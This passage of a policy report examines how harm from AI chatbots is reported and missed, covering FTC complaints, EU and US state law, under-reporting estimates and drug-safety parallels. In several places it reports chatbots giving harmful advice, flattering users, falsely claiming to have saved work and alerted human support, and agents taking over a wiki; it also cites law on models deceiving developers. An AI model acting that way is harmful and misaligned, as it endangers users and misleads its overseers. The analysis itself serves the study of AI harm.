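# What harm reports on AI chatbots miss, and what can complement them

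## What harm reporting is and who has to report

Harm reporting means collecting accounts of damage from a product already in use, and acting on them. Medicine and aviation have done this for decades, but the practice is new and scattered for AI chatbots, which are AI systems that people use through conversation. Some chatbots are general assistants, like OpenAI's ChatGPT. Others are companion chatbots, which people use for an ongoing personal or emotional relationship. Users, relatives, clinicians and journalists provide accounts of harm, which go to company web forms, consumer-protection agencies, courts and a few public databases. Since 2025, some laws have also required AI companies to file reports themselves. For products with hundreds of millions of users, the share of harm that reporting reveals depends on who notices it and what each recipient counts as harm.

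### One complaint and where it went

In March 2025 a Utah woman in her fifties complained about ChatGPT to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. She said her son was having a delusional breakdown, and that the chatbot was advising him not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She had paid nothing for the service and wanted help stopping the advice. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* printed her complaint and several others from a set of 93 about ChatGPT, which the FTC had received over roughly a year and released under freedom-of-information law. The FTC had removed identifying details, so Gizmodo could not check her account.

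She made the first decision in the chain. She had to suspect the chatbot, and then think of reporting a delusion to a consumer agency. The company was the obvious place to report it first, but she could not find a contact number for it.

OpenAI has a web form for reporting harmful content, and directs users to it when explaining how it complies with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested the form in September 2025. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, got harmful answers about self-harm and eating disorders from ChatGPT, and reported the 20 worst individually. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, they received one reply in two weeks. It came after seven days and didn't indicate which report it answered. Twenty reports from one fake account are weak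 evidence of how OpenAI treats complaints in general. Still, OpenAI decides whether to answer a report, and the researchers could not see what happened to the other 19.

The complaint went into the FTC's Consumer Sentinel, a database that the agency shares with law enforcement. An FTC spokesperson told the news site FedScoop that the agency uses complaints to target investigations and inform consumers about fraud trends, but does not respond to each one. When FedScoop published *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*, the database held about 200 complaints against major AI companies, many of them about billing and a lack of customer service. The spokesperson did not say whether the agency was using any of these complaints in an investigation.

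The public AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors decide what to list and how to group it. Its *Incident 1106* groups reports from March to June 2025 of chatbots that allegedly reinforced delusional thinking, including the case of a man who reportedly followed ChatGPT's advice to misuse ketamine and isolate himself. The Utah complaint fits the theme and the dates, but nothing shows that it is included. The other large public database, the AI Incidents Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), draws on news coverage, so it can include only harms that journalists have covered.

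### Six terms

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm. In May 2026 the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student who had died of an overdose, sued OpenAI. ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death* reports their main claim, that ChatGPT advised him to take Xanax for nausea caused by kratom, a herbal supplement. The OECD's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Advice Allegedly Leads to Fatal Overdose* (2026) records the case based on the allegation, before any court had ruled on it. A *near miss* is the same event without the injury, for example if a student got the same advice but a room-mate took the pills away.

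*Exposure* is how many people use a system, how often and for how long. It is the denominator of any harm rate, and it is easy to get wrong. OpenAI put ChatGPT's users at about 700 million a week when Gizmodo obtained its 93 complaints, or one complaint for every 7.5 million weekly users. That is not a meaningful rate, because it divides a year of complaints to an American agency by a week of use worldwide.

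The *background rate* is how often an outcome would occur without the product. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1253* is based on OpenAI's own estimate that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users each week show signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thinking or emotional dependence on the chatbot. Some of them would have been ill anyway. If one person in 10,000 began a delusional episode each month (an invented rate), 700 million users would include 70,000 such people a month even if the chatbot had no effect.

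*Attribution* is the judgement that the chatbot caused a particular harm, wholly or in part. The parents of Adam Raine say that ChatGPT acted as their son's "suicide coach", while OpenAI, as PolitiFact reports, called the death a tragedy and denied responsibility for it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts a malfunction as a cause if the harm, in its concrete form, would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. It also counts indirect causes, as when a wrong analysis of a scan leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. This test could apply to disputes over chatbots, but it is hard to apply when a person was already unwell and talked to a chatbot for months, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the conversations.

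*Diffuse harm* is small or hard to notice in each case but large in total, or it falls on a group rather than on identifiable people. A sycophantic chatbot, which agrees with users or flatters them at the expense of good advice, might leave millions of people slightly too sure of bad decisions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, and concludes that detection then relies entirely on reports from the people affected. Such reports are not much help with sycophancy, because the flattered users don't know there is anything to report.

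### Whether a near miss counts

The bodies that collect harm reports disagree about what to include, and Sidhu and colleagues sort their definitions by whether they require harm to have already happened. The AI Incident Database uses a broad definition that covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system, so the case of the student with the attentive room-mate would qualify. A third public catalogue, the AIAAIC Repository, also includes events that could have caused harm but didn't.

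The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system has directly or indirectly led to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, human or labour rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls events that might have led to such harm "hazards" and labels the rest "complementary information". For example, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025) gave this third label to a press article about a new position at OpenAI for managing AI risks, because the article described neither a harm nor a specific danger.

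The EU's AI Act has the narrowest definition of the three. It defines only "serious incident", not "incident", and its list resembles the OECD's but with higher thresholds: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Act excludes near misses, so the room-mate's intervention would be an entry in one database and count as a hazard in another, but European law would not require anyone to report it.

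There is disagreement about which of these is right. Dixon and Frase, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, want mandatory reports of all incidents, including near misses. Sidhu and colleagues add that mature high-risk industries build near-miss surveillance into their detection systems and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. But more reports mean more work for the companies that write them and the officials who read them. The Commission's draft argues that without a filter for seriousness, authorities would receive a flow of reports that call for no action. However, such a filter removes the events that look trivial individually but are severe in aggregate. The existing definitions also don't settle how to count such harm. For example, Incident 1253 covers hundreds of thousands of people a week and is recorded as one entry, as is a single overdose.

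### European law in December 2026

The EU AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. The better-known one, *Article 73*, hardly applies to chatbots. It requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, a national product regulator, in the country where it happened. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across several member states. If time is short, the provider can submit an incomplete report first.

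An AI system can be high-risk because of its purpose. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* lists the relevant areas as employment, education, policing, migration, the courts, access to essential services, critical infrastructure and biometrics. A system is also high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one. Neither category covers keeping a lonely person company or answering questions about pills, so most general assistants and companions are not high-risk. A chatbot that screened job applicants would be high-risk, and if it rejected those of one ethnicity, its provider would have to report it.

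The Utah case would not trigger a report under Article 73 even if it had happened in Europe, because ChatGPT, as the son used it, is not a high-risk system. A mental injury can qualify, since the Commission's draft counts a "serious psychological disease" as serious harm to health if it impairs day-to-day functioning. Even for a therapy chatbot that the law treats as a medical device, Article 73 requires reports only of fundamental-rights infringements.

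The two-day rule would not cover diffuse harm such as a general chatbot slowly making a population more anxious. The draft guidance names public health and the functioning of democratic institutions among the collective interests, but the event must also qualify as a serious incident and involve a high-risk system. The chatbot example meets neither condition.

Article 73 also has no practical effect yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union amended the Act and moved the core high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The new dates apply to the chapter that defines high-risk systems and do not mention Article 73. However, Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, and no system is legally high-risk until that chapter takes effect. Latvijas Banka therefore gives the later dates for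 the reporting duty too. The amendment also changes who receives the reports in many cases. A company that makes both the system and its underlying general-purpose model will report to the AI Office, the EU-level regulator, instead of the national authority.

Article 55 matters more for chatbots. It requires providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market, to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. This duty applies whatever a particular application is for. The July amendments did not change it, according to the law firm Cooley. It has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

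A voluntary code of practice defines "undue delay" in days. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the limits as two days for critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, including harm to mental health. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign the code must also look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and outsiders a clear channel for reporting.

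If Sam Nelson had lived in the EU, his death would plausibly have required a report within ten days, because a reasonable suspicion of causation is enough. The Utah son's breakdown might have fallen under the 15-day limit, depending on how severe it was. Neither the room-mate's near miss nor a user's growing dependence that no doctor saw would have required a report. Companion chatbots that run on smaller models, outside the systemic-risk class, are not covered by Article 55.

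The first serious-incident report since enforcement began concerned AI agents rather than chatbot conversations. OpenAI's agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months in 2026, producing about 18,000 posts and passing messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission confirmed the filing but would not say when it arrived. Nobody had shown measurable harm, so none of the code's deadlines clearly applied. Outside researchers found the wiki, not OpenAI or the AI Office. A reporting duty does little when the company has not noticed the incident, and a private conversation that goes wrong leaves far less for outsiders to find than a public website does.

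### American state law

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. As Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), in *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, summarise it, developers of the largest models must make their safety protocols public and notify California's Office of Emergency Services of any "critical safety incident". The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues set out the four kinds of event that qualify:

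- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

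The fourth does not require an injury, so SB 53 is broader than the EU definition in that respect. A developer may have to report that a model deceived it even if nobody was hurt. But SB 53 is far narrower on the harms that matter for chatbot users. A developer would have to report a chatbot that helped someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, but ordinarily not one that talked a person into stopping their medication, even if the person died or the chatbot did the same to a thousand people one at a time.

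New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses California's definition of a safety incident, so it has the same gap for harm to individual users. An earlier version tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

California's SB 243 is the only statute here written with vulnerable chatbot users in mind. It covers companion chatbots and requires operators to have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count it among three such state laws already in effect, with nine more due in 2027. All 12 require operators to detect suicidal talk and refer the user to crisis services. Starting in July 2027, SB 243 also requires operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued and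 what protocols they follow.

That report is due every year, whether or not anyone has been harmed, and it counts how often the safeguard is used. The total rises each time a user mentions suicide and receives a hotline number, even if the number doesn't help. It leaves out users whose hints the chatbot misses, including any who die. It would also leave out the Utah son, who was delusional but, by his mother's account, not suicidal. A rising count could mean more distress, better detection or just more users, and nobody could tell which without exposure figures.

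### What reporting can find that testing cannot

Despite these gaps, reports are useful because they can reveal failures that nobody anticipated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that tests before release check for anticipated failures under controlled conditions, while real use produces others. Automated monitoring after release has the same weakness to a lesser degree. They cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3% of production incidents. Those incidents were faults in cloud services, not injuries to users, so the figure shows only that automated monitoring leaves many faults for people to catch.

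The FTC complaints contain better examples, although nobody has verified them. In one, a chronically ill user in Pennsylvania described writing with ChatGPT for several days in April 2025. According to the user, the chatbot claimed that it had saved the work and alerted human support staff, and that help was on its way. The user reported that no help was coming, that the files were mostly blank, and that their blood pressure spiked dangerously during the wait. A tester could write a check for such false promises of help in an afternoon, but only after learning that the problem exists.

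In another complaint that FedScoop obtained, a person said their psychiatrist had seen them improve with the help of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. When OpenAI abruptly withdrew the model, the user reported shaking uncontrollably and being unable to eat, and the psychiatrist adjusted their medication. Even a thorough examination of the new model's answers would not have revealed this harm, because the person described it as coming from the loss of the old model.

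## Why reports miss harm

The Utah mother's complaint reached a federal database because she noticed that something was wrong with her son, connected it with ChatGPT and wrote to the FTC, and because the FTC kept her complaint. If any of these four steps doesn't happen, the harm isn't recorded. The chances of completing each step multiply, so nearly all harm can go unrecorded even if no single step is very hard.

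### The reporting chain

The number of reports to expect about a product is:

*expected reports = users × excess harm rate × P(noticed) × P(attributed) × P(reported) × P(accepted)*

The excess harm rate includes only harms beyond the background rate, so the first two terms give the number of harms the chatbot causes. Each probability applies to the harms left after the previous step. For example, P(attributed) is the share of noticed harms that somebody blames on the chatbot.

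Suppose a chatbot with 100 million users causes one extra harm per 10,000 users in a year, or 10,000 in total. Somebody notices half of these harms (5,000), and somebody suspects the chatbot in a fifth of those (1,000). One in 20 of these suspicions leads to a report (50), and half of the reports meet the recipient's criteria. The record then contains 25 cases, or a quarter of one per cent of the harms. These probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for chatbots.

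A regulator cannot work out how many harms a chatbot caused from the number of reports alone. A chatbot that caused 100 harms would produce 25 reports if a quarter of them were reported, but one that caused many more harms could produce the same number if a smaller share were reported.

Even if everyone who suspected a chatbot of causing harm filed a report, and the recipients accepted every report, the record would still contain only 1,000 of the 10,000 harms. Web forms and filing deadlines mostly improve filing and acceptance. They can't recover harms that nobody noticed or that everybody blamed on something else.

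A single set of probabilities is also too simple, because some harms are far more likely than others to be recorded. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) describes a similar chain with six filters and argues that the biases at each filter compound. An acute, dramatic injury to an articulate English speaker is much more likely to reach a public database than a slow and subtle one. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 harms are acute and a fifth of them are recorded, while only one in 2,000 of the other 9,900 is. The record again contains about 25 cases, but 20 of them are acute, so a reader would conclude that most of the harm is acute when the true share is 1%.

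Some evidence on the individual steps comes from medicine. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* describes a survey of health professionals, 55 of whom had never reported a drug reaction. Of these, 43 said they would have done so if they had recognised one. They may have overstated their willingness to report, but the result suggests that many reports are lost before anyone considers filling in a form.

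Injuries can also go unreported even when they are unmistakable. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening reaction, usually to a drug, in which the skin detaches. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study that found 674 episodes over six years, only 4% of which reached the national reporting programme.

At the last step, the recipient's definition of an incident can exclude slow harm as well as near misses. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) draws on two public databases that define an incident as a single event, and notes that they are therefore unlikely to include harms that build up without a triggering event. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that California's SB 53 does not provide for adding small incidents together. EU rules do require banks and other financial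 firms to combine computer failures that share a root cause.

### Rare injuries and common ones

P(attributed) depends heavily on how common the outcome already is. Suppose that 14 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. Among 100 million chatbot users, that would be 14,000 deaths a year even if the chatbot had no effect. If the chatbot raised the rate by 5%, it would add 700. If it instead caused 700 cases of a condition that would otherwise affect only ten of these users a year, nearly all the cases would be due to the chatbot.

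| | Common outcome (suicide) | Rare condition |
|---|---|---|
| Cases without the chatbot | 14,000 | 10 |
| Cases the chatbot adds | 700 | 700 |
| Chance that any one case is an added one | about 1 in 21 | about 99 in 100 |
| Reports without the chatbot's effect, if 1% of all cases reach the record | 140 | 0.1 |
| Reports with the chatbot's effect, at the same 1% | 147 | 7 |

A doctor who sees a patient with the rare condition has good reason to ask what is new in the patient's life. A coroner looking at one of the 14,700 suicides has no such reason, because 20 in 21 of those deaths would have happened anyway. The number of reports wouldn't reveal the harm either, because chance alone would move a count of 140 up or down by about 12. Seven more reports would not stand out from that variation, but seven reports of a condition that almost never occurs would start an investigation.

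A complete count of deaths would show harm better than reports do. Random variation in 14,000 deaths is only about 120, so analysts could detect 700 more if they knew how many deaths there would have been without chatbots. Most cases go unreported, so a small change in a common outcome doesn't show up in reports.

Suicide is a common kind of death, but a transcript in which a chatbot encouraged it is distinctive, and some deaths have been blamed on chatbots only because of such transcripts. Still, a disturbing transcript does not prove that the person would otherwise have lived, a problem that also arises in court. An innocuous transcript does not rule out an effect either, because months of long conversations might have replaced the person's friends.

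Drug safety specialists make the same distinction between rare and common outcomes. According to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, voluntary reports capture rare events that are strongly attributable to drugs, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. Healthcare databases are better for investigating heart disease and cancer, which are common even among people who don't take the drug.

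### Thalidomide and rofecoxib

Thalidomide caused the standard example of a distinctive injury. The German company Chemie Grünenthal launched the drug in the late 1950s as a sedative, and doctors soon also prescribed it for morning sickness. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) reports that companies marketed it in 46 countries and that more than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations. The most striking was phocomelia, in which the long bones of the arm or leg are short or missing, so that a hand may grow almost directly from the shoulder.

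Doctors noticed these births quickly because the condition had been so rare, but they took longer to find the cause. They considered genes, pollution and nuclear radiation, according to *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*, a biographical article about an American physician who investigated the disaster. In 1961 Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia independently identified the drug. Companies withdrew it from most of the world by 1962, and the births stopped. So case reports worked, but they took about four years even though the injury was obvious.

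Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, caused heart attacks, which are common anyway among older people with arthritis. It went on sale in 1999, and more than 80 million people worldwide used it, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026). In 2000, a clinical trial found that 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004, after another trial compared it with a placebo and found the same danger.

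Voluntary reports played almost no part in this. In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) reconstructed what the World Health Organization's international database of drug reactions would have shown at each date. The database received its first report naming rofecoxib as the suspected cause of a heart attack in the last quarter of 2003. The usual statistical test checks whether a drug and an event appear together in reports at least twice as often as expected, using a cautious estimate. Rofecoxib and heart attacks did not pass this test until the last quarter of 2004, after the drug had left the market.

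Health records from several European countries would have shown a strong association in 2000, though the method did not correct for other differences between users and non-users. Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British records to compare patients with their own earlier history, and found that the danger was detectable within two years of launch.

The harm from rofecoxib that reporting missed was probably much larger than thalidomide's. David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), told a Senate committee in 2004 that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. His superior at the FDA disputed these figures at the same hearing (Los Angeles Times, 2004), but a study Graham had done with a health insurer, which he considered very conservative, still gave nearly 28,000. He testified that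 he had worried about the drug early on because millions of people would take it and heart attacks are fairly common, so even a small rise in risk could seriously harm tens of thousands (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*).

A rough calculation for rofecoxib suggests what share of harm gets through the whole chain and is reported. Moslemzadeh and colleagues apply one trial's excess of 16 heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients to all 80 million users, which gives a possible 1.3 million extra cardiovascular events. By the end of 2010, the international database contained 2,422 reports of heart attacks with rofecoxib, or about 20 per 10,000 extra events. This is close to the 25 in 10,000 for the invented chatbot, but the match is partly luck. The 1.3 million includes strokes and assumes that every user had the trial patients' risk, and some of the reported heart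 attacks would have happened without the drug.

### How much drug reporting misses

The broadest estimate comes from *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), which reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study had searched intensively for drug reactions in a hospital or general practice. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had never reached the official reporting system. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

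The implied number of reactions varies widely across this range. If reporting misses 82% of reactions, the true number is between five and six times the number of reports. At 94% it is about 17 times, and at 98% it is 50 times. So even in medicine, an official can't multiply reports by a standard factor to get the true number of harms.

Serious reactions often went unreported too. In five general-practice studies, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, but in five hospital studies it was 95% for serious reactions. Hazell and Shakir measured under-reporting against the reactions that researchers had found, so if the researchers missed some, the true rates were higher.

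### Where chatbots differ from drugs

Because drugs come in fixed doses, Graham's study could compare high-dose rofecoxib, which raised the risk of heart attack and sudden death 3.7-fold relative to a rival drug, with low-dose rofecoxib, which raised it 1.5-fold. A risk that grows with the dose is useful evidence of causation. Chatbot use has no comparable unit of dose. If dose were measured in hours, two people who each spend an hour a day with the same model would have the same dose, even if one is fixing spreadsheets and the other is discussing whether her neighbours are spying on her.

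Nobody prescribes chatbots. A prescription creates a dated record of who took what, and Moslemzadeh and colleagues used such records to check whether patients had been taking rofecoxib in the three months before a heart attack. A prescription also means that a doctor trained to think about side effects knows the patient is taking the drug. The doctor of a heavy chatbot user may not know that the patient uses one. However, the chatbot company often has the whole conversation, which is a more detailed record of exposure than any pharmacy keeps, though outsiders normally can't see it.

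Chatbots also change over time, which makes reports from different periods hard to combine. Rofecoxib was the same molecule in 2004 as in 1999, so doctors could add up reports from different years. Mengesha and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's published figures that ChatGPT's default model gave undesired replies in about 60% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

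A chatbot can easily be replaced before a report of harm arrives. For driverless cars, another kind of AI with public incident records, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a mean delay of 170 days between the event and the report in the AI Incident Database. With a similar delay for chatbots, an accurate report of harm in June 2025 would have described a product that no longer existed when the report arrived.

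These differences mostly make reporting harder for chatbots than for drugs, so the share of harms that goes unreported is probably higher for chatbots than the 94% from medicine. This is a judgement, and no one has done the intensive search for chatbot harms needed to check it.

### Many people at small risk

Reports tend to draw attention to the people who suffered most, and then to what made them vulnerable. In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985) used Down's syndrome to show why this can miss most of a problem. In the figures he used, mothers aged 40 and over had by far the highest risk, but they had only 1% of all births and 13% of the affected babies. Mothers under 30 had the lowest risk, below one in 1,000, but they had about half of the affected babies because there were so many of them.

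The same could be true of chatbots. Suppose that one million of the 100 million users are especially vulnerable, and that two in 1,000 of them, or 2,000 people, come to harm. If the risk for the other 99 million is 25 times smaller, at eight in 100,000, another 7,920 people come to harm. A safeguard that prevented all harm to the vulnerable group would still leave about four-fifths of the cases.

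Chatbots may or may not fit this pattern. If the vulnerable users' risk were one in 100, they would account for 10,000 cases, and a targeted safeguard would prevent most of the harm. No one has measured how the risk is distributed, and reports are a poor way to measure it because they over-represent dramatic cases.

Rose also argued that the hardest cause to identify is one that affects everybody. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, he wrote, studies comparing sick people with healthy ones would lead doctors to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because patients would differ from others only in their susceptibility. Comparisons between chatbot users and non-users have the same problem as chatbot use becomes nearly universal. A clinician examining the reported cases will find prior illness, isolation or youth. These factors may be real, but the clinician may then overlook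 the chatbot use that patients share with everyone else.

Rose's remedy was to lower the risk of the whole population a little, which for a chatbot might mean making the default model less flattering to everyone. He acknowledged that such a measure offers each person little benefit, so few people are keen on it, and that even a small side effect can cancel out the benefit. He cited a trial of a cholesterol-lowering drug that seemed to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about one in 1,000 people a year. A change to every chatbot conversation would need evidence that it did not, for instance, drive away people who were getting useful support.

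### Four kinds of missed harm

Some harms are *unnoticed*. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbots and mental health, lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep, withdrawal from other people and attention that narrows around the chatbot. These can all develop even when no reply is overtly unsafe. Someone who sleeps 40 minutes less than last year probably doesn't think of it as an injury, and the change didn't happen on any one date.

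Other harms go unreported because the user welcomes the replies that cause them. A man whose chatbot agrees that his sister has always undermined him may feel understood for the first time in years, and stop answering her calls. He knows what the chatbot said and likes it. Researchers have found that users approve of some harmful replies, so neither asking people whether they are satisfied nor giving them a more convenient complaint form would solve this problem.

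*Delayed* harm goes unreported mostly because people don't attribute it to its cause. The British rofecoxib data showed no clear increase in risk during the first month of use, but after more than six months of continuous use the risk was 25% higher than among past users. A patient who has felt fine on a tablet for half a year has little reason to suspect it. Chatbot users who drift towards delusion do so over days or weeks, usually without a clear tipping point. By the time anyone looks for a cause, the user may also have lost a job or been through a break-up, which could be blamed instead.

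Finally, harm can be *borne by others*. Most of the people whom thalidomide injured most severely had not taken it themselves. If a conversation with a chatbot leads someone to stop answering their sister's calls, it has harmed her too, though she never saw it and may not know that a chatbot was involved. Children depend on others to speak for them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 AI incidents involving children and found that every account came from a third party, such as a journalist, a litigant or a regulator. Some harm falls on no particular person, such as the loss in value of human artists' work that *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* mentions.

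A single harm can have several of these features at once. The man welcomes his estrangement from his sister, it takes months to develop, and it hurts someone else. Each feature lowers a different probability in the chain, so a harm could affect a great many families and produce no reports.

### Whether a biased count can show a trend

Reports can still show whether harm is rising or falling, even if they miss most of it. If a quarter of one per cent of harms always get reported, a rise from 25 reports to 50 means that harm has doubled, even if nobody knows that percentage. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a stable bias in AI incident data cancels out when analysts compare two periods, provided that they measure in the same way both times.

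The condition is that the product of the four probabilities stays the same. If a famous lawsuit makes relatives twice as likely to suspect a chatbot, P(attributed) rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and reports rise from 25 to 50 with no additional harm. If the company also halves the true harm that year, reports stay at 25 and don't show the improvement.

The condition failed badly for rofecoxib. Patadia and colleagues found that 93% of the heart attacks in the international database had happened before Merck withdrew the drug, but people reported them only afterwards. Reports rose steeply after the withdrawal, probably because of publicity and perhaps also because lawyers were looking for clients. Chatbots have had much publicity and several prominent lawsuits since 2025, so the same distortion is likely.

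Abraham and colleagues tested the stable-bias argument using data on driverless cars. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions, usually including minor ones, within ten days. They compared this mandatory record from January 2019 to February 2025 with the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news coverage. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for late reporting raised it to 0.199 at most. They also used each source separately to assign each month a phase, such as "rapid expansion". The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

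This is partly because the database never had more than four driverless-car incidents in a month. But a car crash is easy to notice, has an exact date and plainly involves the car, none of which is true of slow harm from chatbots.

Even an accurate trend in total harm is hard to interpret without figures on how much people use chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that conversations in which American users sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm tripled from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. They estimated that those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The number of conversations with such replies therefore grew by two-thirds, while their share of all the support conversations fell by nearly half. The estimates assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and they count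 bad replies, not injuries.

The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. If the reporting bias had been stable, entries should have grown about as fast as the bad replies, but they grew sixfold. A starting count of two is too small to prove much, and some of the later entries described safety tests or whole groups of users instead of individual cases. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that harm of this kind is too diffuse, private or personal for incident reporting, and that measuring it requires surveys and company data.

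## What incident databases, lawsuits and clinical cases show

The cases that get through the reporting chain end up mostly in three public databases, court files and medical journals. They show how a chatbot can hurt someone, sometimes message by message. Journalists, lawyers and doctors choose cases for reasons that have little to do with how common the harm is, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

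### How the databases find cases

The AI Incident Database depends on a small group of volunteers. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it in 2026, it had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit incidents they happen to read about in articles, though some use keyword alerts to find more. After editors had reviewed the submissions, the database held 1,460 incidents. The AIAAIC Repository works similarly. The public can submit incidents for its editors to review, and most of the material comes from news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025).

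The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collects incidents automatically from news coverage. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. A language model then sorts the groups into incidents, hazards and irrelevant stories. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents in the monitor, over six times as many as in the AI Incident Database.

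Duplication explains part of that difference. The monitor compares articles within a rolling four-day window, so it can count a follow-up story a month later as a new incident. A single death could appear when it happens, again when the family sues and again when the case settles. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

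The automated labels can also overstate the evidence. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* lists a Danish study of psychiatric patients as one incident. The entry's AI-generated explanation is that chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". But Aarhus University's announcement of the study, *New research*, states that the study does not document a direct causal relationship.

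Databases that rely on the news favour harm that is sudden and new. The tenth death of the same kind is less newsworthy than the first, so the number of entries could level off while the harm keeps growing. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's stories into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage while others fade or come and go. A theme could fade because the harm became rarer or because editors lost interest, and it's impossible to tell which from the coverage alone.

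Harm without a clear event is also often excluded at the last step, when a database decides what counts as an incident. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) report in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that two years after the AI Incident Database opened to the public, its review queue had a backlog of "issues" that did not meet its criteria for an incident.

Companies could correct or complete these records, but rarely do. The AI Incident Database began tagging official responses from developers and deployers in 2023. Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8% of the incidents added since then had such a response. They also found tentative signs that organisations harmed by AI get more substantial responses than individual users.

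### What 1,331 incidents involving children show

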